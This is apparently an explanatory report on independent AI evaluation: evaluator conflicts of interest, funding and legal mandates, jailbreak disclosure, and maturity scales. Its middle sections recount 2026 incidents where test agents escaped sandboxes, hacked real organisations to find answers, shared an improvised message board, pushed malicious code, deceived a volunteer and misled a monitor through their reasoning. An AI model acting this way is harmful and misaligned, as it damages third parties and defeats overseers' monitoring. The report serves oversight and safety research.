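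After people involved with the Forum directed him to AEF-1, he examined its text. His criticism of the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) is more specific and harder to dismiss. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer a month earlier, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

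Bak-Coleman found cases where this gap mattered. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another contributor, to a METR report that covered OpenAI, had recently left the company, which the checklist did not show. For the first case, he links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the checklist did not require. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to clearly disclose relevant conflicts. A careful evaluator would therefore disclose a job offer anyway, but someone less careful could complete the checklist without noticing the problem. A question about recent and prospective employment would fix this and would take almost no effort to add.

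AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

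He also imagines an evaluator, Andy, whose sister runs the AI company he is testing. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity pays for Andy's evaluations. During the test, the sister offers Andy a much better-paid job. Andy also knows that a harsh report could end his access. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The example is extreme, but real donors can have similar interests. A foundation whose wealth depends on shares in an AI company could lose money if an evaluator it funds reported a serious danger.

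### The evaluators' replies

METR has itself disclosed many ties to AI companies. In one evaluation report, it said that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI companies' products gave it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people who worked on that evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR also says that it takes no payment from the companies or their employees and chooses its own methods. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence.

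METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which is some evidence that these ties haven't kept it quiet. But one critical review can't rule out a milder bias, such as choosing the gentler of two reasonable wordings. To detect that, researchers would need evaluators with different ties to assess the same evidence separately.

A second reply is that experts without ties are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A strict four-year ban on former AI company staff could exclude many who know how to get the best performance from a model. Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Including them would widen the pool, although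 some would need time to learn the methods.

Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from medicine as an example of good practice. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a relevant company may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee help design and run a test of an OpenAI model, and have colleagues without such ties decide what the report concludes. This would keep the expertise, provided the organisation has enough other people who understand the results.

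The conflict of interest that Andy worries about, an evaluator's need for future access, is the hardest to remove. METR discloses this incentive, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for its next assessment.

### Remedies for dependence

**Pooled funding** would keep evaluators from depending financially on the companies they test. Several developers, or developers and governments together, would pay into a fund that someone else distributes. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* models its proposal on TÜV, the German inspection associations that began by checking steam boilers. It argues for creating such institutions before the first disaster. Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and says it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent.

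A fund would help SecureBio, which sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. It would help METR less, because METR already refuses companies' money. METR depends on developers mainly for access, which a fund couldn't require them to provide.

**Accreditation** would help developers and the public identify competent evaluators. An accrediting body could also assign an evaluator to each model, so that developers could not pick the most lenient one. Fathom has promoted legislation for "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry standards body that would also accredit auditors. But evaluators would then need approval from an organisation run by the companies they test, which would give them another reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

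Under the EU's code of practice, an outside evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. Developers that sign the code are expected to use such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. The security criterion is reasonable for anyone handling an unprotected model, but meeting it may be expensive for a small university group.

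**Government testing** avoids commercial conflicts of interest, but a government institute without legal powers can also lack enough time or access. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking before releasing the model in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance and the outside red-teaming it had arranged.

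A legal mandate would most directly change the balance of power between companies and outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Specifying the extent is essential because a company could otherwise comply with a four-day test. Lawmakers could set a minimum testing period, guarantee access to the version that the company will release, and forbid retaliation against evaluators and the staff who speak to them, all without choosing a benchmark or a pass mark.

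Staffing a mandatory minimum testing period seems manageable, despite the objection that there are too few evaluators. If six companies each released four major models a year, a 20-day test of every model would take 480 working days a year, or about two full-time teams for each area of risk. More teams would be needed in practice because releases often come close together. The main burden would fall on the companies, which would have to finish their models earlier or release them later. In a competitive market, they would have a strong reason to resist. A company that waits 20 days voluntarily gives its rivals a head start, which is a reason to apply the rule to all companies at once.

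### What American law requires

No American law requires developers to have a third party evaluate their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed compulsory audits before release.

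The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements, including the federal centre's testing agreements. The September commitments came with no plan for regulation. The White House also has a voluntary review process. Altman said GPT-6 Astra had gone through it and that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a göre, yeni model "GPT-6 Astra" üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını bulabiliyor*. Outsiders cannot judge from this developer's summary how thorough the government's review was. An evaluator reporting against AEF-1 would have to disclose which versions it tested and how long it had them.

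## How incidents and flaw reports change later tests

People discover some failures only while a test is running or after the evaluator has delivered the report. These failures improve later tests if somebody works out the cause and passes the lesson on. The table shows the steps of this feedback loop, who usually carries them out and how they go wrong.

| Step | Who usually does it | How it breaks down |
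|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers and evaluators, from logs and alerts | Nobody reads most of the logs |
| Report | Staff or outside researchers | The news doesn't reach anyone who can act on it |
| Diagnose | The model's developer | The developer is judging its own product |
| Fix | The developer, or whoever owns the test | The repair covers only the known case |
| Retest | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | The model recognises the retest as a simulation |
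| Share | Whoever chooses to publish | Embarrassing incidents stay private |

Nobody is responsible for the whole process by which incidents and flaw reports change later tests. The best evidence of how it works comes from a series of accidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026, because several of the organisations involved published long accounts of what went wrong.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

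In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first warning came about six weeks earlier, in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board that agents shared. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

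OpenAI found faults in both the model and the test. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat here. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An impossible task only lowers the score in an ordinary benchmark, but here such tasks gave very persistent agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere.

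Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and checked part of this diagnosis, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings fell outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

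### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, across three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

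Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

The large review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. In them it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic published these results in September, along with a much longer analysis of why the models had behaved as they did.

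The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. It published harmful software that 15 real systems installed.
- **An unreleased research model** stopped when it realised that its target was real.
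- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to abandon its task eight times after accidentally making it impossible. The command for giving up didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and the model went on to attack outside systems.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and considered the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. In September it withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

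The new diagnosis relies partly on replays. Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and recorded its next actions. Opus 4.7 acted against the real target in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the target was real. Clearer signs that the target was real also barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

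The replays also showed that July's most encouraging result, in which the newest of the three models (a research model) stopped by itself, was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That is probably right, but a sealed environment would also have hidden the models' recklessness. The test had other faults. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look, and in one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

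All of this is a developer's analysis of its own models. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published findings on the incidents yet. Its November report on AI research at Anthropic was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

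### How the news spread

Irregular's faulty setup had affected other customers. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in Irregular's tests, and Meta disclosed one the next day (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said it was writing a paper on safe testing (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests. METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

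OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered incidents going back to January that might otherwise have stayed unknown. This is good evidence that sharing works. However, companies still have a lot of discretion over what they disclose. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI did not disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, until journalists revealed it.

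AISI's own incident had a different cause, because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

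In some of AISI's runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

### New rules for running tests

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), set requirements for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Tests run offline by default, and the evaluator checks the connection before each evaluation. Before the real test, evaluators should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that every task is solvable. During the test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

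Prompts must now state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the setup is wrong, whereas a factual statement would mislead the model. The replays of Opus 4.7 support this change, since only a clear prohibition stopped it completely.

OpenAI and AISI made similar changes. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in every test that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require its teams to justify internet access.

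ExploitGym would easily have met AISI's older requirement of at least one solved sample. But proving that each of its 898 difficult tasks is solvable takes expert time, especially for the hardest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model.

Monitors need testing too. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

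### Turning incidents into tests

Anthropic has added three scenarios based on the summer's incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In another, the model can't finish an ordinary programming task without probing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely of its models to probe the sandbox, although its chart shows 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

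The third scenario imitates the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried it out, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Including that model was good practice, because without it the production models' results could have meant that the test could not elicit the behaviour.

Anthropic admits that these retests can't show what the newer models would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation, as happened in the original incidents. In the retests, the models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that they thought the environment was simulated. The scores may also be too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the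 newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests.

Like fixed sets of jailbreaks, these scenarios will become less informative as developers train models to handle them. Anthropic already gives models impossible tasks in training and rewards them for stopping.

### How outside researchers report flaws

Outsiders find many flaws in models after release, especially jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to report these flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both authors know the system well and have an interest in better terms for testers.

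Their first complaint is that many developers have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Futurism reported that when two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, warned several developers about a jailbreak, some didn't respond and others said it was out of scope.

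OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Finally, developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to grade leniently, since a serious jailbreak is bad publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, though ignoring an emailed warning about a chemical weapon would also look bad in court.

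Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay people for reports, and it covers only jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that this channel is better than the one for weapons more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

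### Lessons from software security

After long disputes, software companies and researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify them all. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

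Many companies also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. AI researchers often can't be sure they have this protection, because trying to get harmful output from a model breaks most developers' usage rules, and a safe harbour written for security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Known software flaws also usually receive a public CVE number, which identifies the flaw in reports and patches, but jailbreaks have no widely used equivalent.

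Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and keep only dangerous details secret. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, is a first step. Researchers from several American universities released it in July 2026.

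The comparison with software is weakest on repairs. A deadline makes sense if the company can fix the flaw in time, which often isn't possible with jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, yet Davies's team at AISI still broke every system it tested. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims can be true, because blocking one class doesn't stop attackers from finding another.

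A jailbreak can also work on models from several companies, even when the models share no code. Each developer then has to find and test its own defence, whereas the maintainer of a faulty software component can write one patch for every program that contains it. Nobody can update the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Assigning each flaw a number would also be hard, since researchers would first have to agree on whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same flaw.

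Deadlines could still work if they applied to the developer's response instead of a complete fix. A developer might have 90 days to acknowledge a report, add what defences it can and tell other affected companies. The researcher could then publish a general description and keep the prompts private.

### Evidence that the loop closes

Some evaluators correct or drop faulty tests. AISI is changing Zero Energy, and Zhu and colleagues repaired the scoring of CVE-Bench. *Evaluation changes, API risks and enforcement issues* reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, because of contamination. These examples don't show what share of known faults evaluators repair.

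There is much less evidence that evaluators systematically design tests from incident databases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Anthropic's new scenarios come from a few prominent cases. A database would cover a broader range of incidents but omit those nobody noticed. If it relied on victims' reports, it would have missed Anthropic's first incidents, because the two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected them.

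Published comparisons of pre-release predictions with post-release behaviour are hard to find. The closest example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later check of a developer's judgement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

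Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded, and the other did not. Alignment tests rated the second version slightly worse, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and the company chose that version because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now regards removing the tasks as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness.

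For a proper check, a developer would first publish a predicted rate. If it predicted that its agents would exceed their permissions in one session out of 100,000, a million sessions should contain about ten cases. Thirty cases would show that the prediction was too low, while none could mean that the agents behaved better than expected or that the monitors missed cases. Anthropic now monitors nearly all of its internal agent use, so it could start with its staff's sessions.

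## Whether the field's maturity can be scored

People who study evaluation often call the field immature, and some have tried to score its maturity. A maturity index is a score for how developed a practice is, usually summed over several dimensions. An index would be convenient for a government deciding where to spend money, but it is useful only if its dimensions track whether test results are correct.

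### What a mature field can do

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) describes three stages of a field's maturity and compares each with a period in the history of aviation. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and agree on few practices, as in the early 1900s, when aviation pioneers were trying to get planes to fly reliably. In the maturation stage, companies, officials, academics and auditors agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo dates this stage of aviation from about 1920 to 1950. In a mature field, formal standards exist, results come with statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

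Apollo thought evaluation was still nascent in January 2024. It cited research in which small changes to a prompt's format moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Rankings also changed with the prompting technique. Google's Gemini Ultra had just beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a new technique. GPT-4 was still ahead when researchers took the majority answer from 32 attempts by each model, and within days Microsoft used another technique to regain the record with GPT-4.

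A mature field, according to Apollo, could answer questions like these about a test:

- What exactly does it measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Do the results hold in other conditions?
- Does a rerun give the same result?
- Does it support a statistical guarantee, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome in normal use?
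- How well do results on today's systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

The guarantee is the most demanding. It would take about 30,000 independent runs without a bad outcome, and the runs would have to resemble normal use, which is much harder than doing many of them.

Parts of the field have since advanced. The international network's agreed guidance on automated benchmarks fits Apollo's middle stage well, while propensity testing still looks nascent. The EU already requires evaluations, even though the field has not reached the last stage. Aviation offers some precedent for legislating before a field matures, since the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than three decades before aviation entered what Apollo considers its mature stage.

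### Why aircraft are an imperfect comparison

Aircraft face far fewer kinds of conditions than language models do. An engineer can describe most of the conditions that affect a wing with a handful of quantities, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and speed. Five quantities with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different prompts of 20 words. Nearly all of those prompts are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

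Engineers also don't need to test every combination of conditions. If a wing holds at −20°C and −40°C, it will very probably hold at −30°C. Evaluators can't infer untested results in this way, because a change of punctuation in a prompt can alter a model's answer.

The two kinds of test also often have different aims. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane can do something, such as fly 5,000 miles safely, whereas someone testing a model for dangerous capabilities often wants to show that it can't do something, whatever the prompt. A failed attempt is weak evidence of that, because a better prompt might have worked.

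Part of the comparison still holds despite these objections. Aircraft are safe partly because operators keep them within approved limits, and a company can do something similar with an agent. If a bank's agent can only look up balances and block lost cards, testers have far fewer situations to cover. Such limits help less with a general chatbot, and hardly at all with an open model whose users choose the conditions. Evaluators can also be useful without guaranteeing safety, since one convincing break-in is enough reason to act.

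Some tests of general-purpose models may therefore never be able to reach Apollo's final stage. On a scale that reserves its top grade for statistical guarantees, those tests could not earn that grade however much they improved.

### The case for an evaluation science

Medicine may be a closer parallel, because a drug trial can't cover every patient or every use that doctors later find for the drug. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) use medicine, cars and other fields to argue that AI evaluation should become a science. Researchers would have theories they can test and instruments whose results are consistent and hold in other settings, and they would keep improving both. The paper contrasts this with building benchmarks quickly and expecting them to be obsolete within months.

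The paper draws three lessons from older fields. One is that tests have to track real risks, which requires monitoring after release. An American database of vaccine side effects helped researchers find cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Reports of failures can also change the tests. After a database of medical device failures showed problems that differed by race, officials wrote guidelines on whom device trials should include.

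Car safety also shows that people have to keep refining what they measure. Campaigns first concentrated on bad drivers, then on how well a car protects the people inside it, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists too. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues give the example of code that works but that users misunderstand and misapply. A developer who learned of this through monitoring could add a test of how readable the code is.

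Somebody also has to pay for institutions. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project spent $38,000 on access to commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to test 30 models once. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Institutions also need the power to enforce standards. The American road safety agency estimated that vehicle safety improvements saved about 613,500 lives between 1960 and 2012. The campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the earlier progress to enforced standards and recalls, so good crash tests alone probably wouldn't have achieved it.

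Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI is harder to test than most products. Developers design it for open-ended use, the same input can produce different outputs, and some risks develop over months of conversation with one person. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

Their account offers no scale for maturity, but it suggests that a good one would have to distinguish agreement from accuracy. In their example, conflicting readings from early thermometers led scientists to look for a more reliable liquid and eventually to understand temperature better. If everyone had used the same bad thermometer, the readings would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the problem.

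### How older scales assign levels

In a staged model such as Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which companies use to assess how they develop software and other products, each level has a fixed list of practices. An assessment team collects evidence and awards the highest level at which the organisation meets all the requirements, including those of the levels below. Excellent testing therefore can't make up for a lack of control over changes to the code.

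NASA developed technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. A technology is at level 1 when scientists have observed the basic principle behind it, and at level 9 when it has worked in a real mission. It moves up the levels in between by working in increasingly realistic conditions. A sensor that has worked only on a laboratory bench stays around level 4, even if many laboratories have bought it.

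*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes two other designs relevant to AI evaluation. The ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for machine learning systems, has 28 tests in four sections and takes the lowest section score as the final score, so that a team can't neglect any section. The Common Criteria, a standard for assessing the security of IT products, separates what a product is supposed to do from how rigorously someone has checked it. A simple firewall can therefore have a higher assurance level than an elaborate one.

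### The Benchmark Maturity Index

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, August 2026) proposed an index for AI benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain, who work at the Unique Identification Authority of India, a government agency, wanted to know whether Indian models lag behind in areas such as cybersecurity or whether nobody has published the results. They found that only one of the 12 organisations that India's national AI programme supports, Sarvam AI, publishes results across several areas.

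They score each area from 0 to 2 on four dimensions. Two of the dimensions depend on four leading models from outside India: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

- **Standardisation.** An area scores 2 if at least three of the four models report results on the same benchmark, and 1 if at least one model reports a result.
- **Participation.** An area scores 2 if three or four of the models report any result in it, and 1 if one or two do.
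- **Independent verification.** An area scores 1 if outsiders have published scores for some of the relevant benchmarks or models, and 2 if this coverage is broad.
- **National coverage.** An area scores 2 if several Indian organisations report results on several benchmarks, and 1 if participation is narrower.

The sum runs from 0 to 8. Agarwal and Jain call 2–3 Low, 4–5 Moderate, 6–7 High and 8 Very High. The table gives their scores for four of the eight areas, followed by two recalculations. The first drops national coverage and rescales the result to 8 points. The second uses the lowest dimension score instead of the sum, as the ML Test Score does with its sections.

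| Area | Standard-isation | Partici-pation | Independent verification | National coverage | Published total | Without national coverage | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 (High) | 6.7 | 1 |
| Coding | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 (High) | 5.3 | 1 |
| Agentic AI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 (Moderate) | 5.3 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 (Low) | 2.7 | 0 |

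National coverage makes sense for a report on Indian AI, but it is unrelated to a benchmark's quality. Without national coverage, coding and agentic AI tie at 4 points out of 6, and coding drops from High to just above the Moderate band. Coding's full marks for national coverage came partly from HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks that Agarwal and Jain describe as showing signs of saturation. Indian-language AI, which they scored on three dimensions, got all its points from national coverage.

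The choice between a sum and a minimum matters more. Agentic AI is rated Moderate under the sum, although Agarwal and Jain found no independent verification of its scores. The minimum rule would give it 0, the same as cybersecurity. The sum might suit someone who wants to know how much activity there is, but someone deciding whether to rely on a published score needs to know that no independent verification was found.

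Standardisation and participation also overlap heavily. An area automatically gets full marks on both if three models have published results on the same benchmark. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both have published results on a benchmark called ExploitBench. If one more of the four developers published an ExploitBench score, cybersecurity would gain a point on each dimension and move from Low to Moderate, even if nobody had improved the benchmark or checked the results.

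A three-point scale also hides differences. Scientific research has the same scores as cybersecurity, but the two models with reported results in scientific research were tested on different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared.

The zero for independent verification in cybersecurity means that Agarwal and Jain found no independent scores on the public benchmarks they chose. Outside bodies do test models' hacking abilities, AISI and the American centre among them.

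### Whether another rater would agree

Agarwal and Jain call their index exploratory and acknowledge its limits. They have applied it only once, to their own data. They weight the dimensions equally because they have no principled reason for any other weighting, and have not tested how other weights would change the results. Nobody has checked whether a second rater would give the same scores. They also note that national coverage may rise simply because more Indian organisations finish and release their models.

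A second rater might well score coding differently. Agarwal and Jain give it 1 for standardisation because developers are split between older benchmarks and newer ones that test longer programming tasks. But they also report scores for three of the four leading models on SWE-bench Pro, which should earn a 2 by their stated rule. Coding would then score 7, the same as general-purpose AI, and would no longer tie with agentic AI when national coverage is left out. One of the three scores may be a mistake, since the figure for GPT-5.6 is identical to its score on another coding benchmark.

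Agarwal and Jain also describe BrowseComp, a web research test, as the only benchmark with results from leading, mid-sized and Indian models, but their tables show two others, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Small errors like this are common in large tables, so it is worth having a second rater check them.

### Scales for audits, agents and projects

Other recent scales grade something narrower than a field, and each handles one of these problems better.

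*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four **AI Assurance Levels**, which grade an audit by how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusions about a company. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, because a very thorough audit could conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, mostly through the developer's API, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they spend months, interview staff across the company and rerun a sample of its internal tests. At level 3, they monitor for years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything. At level 4, several independent teams would work continuously, with surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware, so that they could detect deliberate deception.

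Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best current practice in January 2026. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were shorter than a typical level 1 audit. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, with internal data and staff interviews, look closer to level 2, although METR was studying the pace of AI research, not auditing the company's safeguards.

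The scale's best feature is that it lists what each level would miss. A level 1 audit, for example, can't detect abilities that require sophisticated elicitation, or anything the company hides. But the levels mainly describe time, access and methods, so two teams could spend the same three weeks with the same access and the less skilled one might find nothing.

**AgentStripes** grades one released version of an AI agent, from 0 to 7 stripes. Naik and colleagues list 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise go on forever. Judges rate each from 0 to 3, and software works out separately how strong the evidence is. The two combine as follows:

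credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence weight

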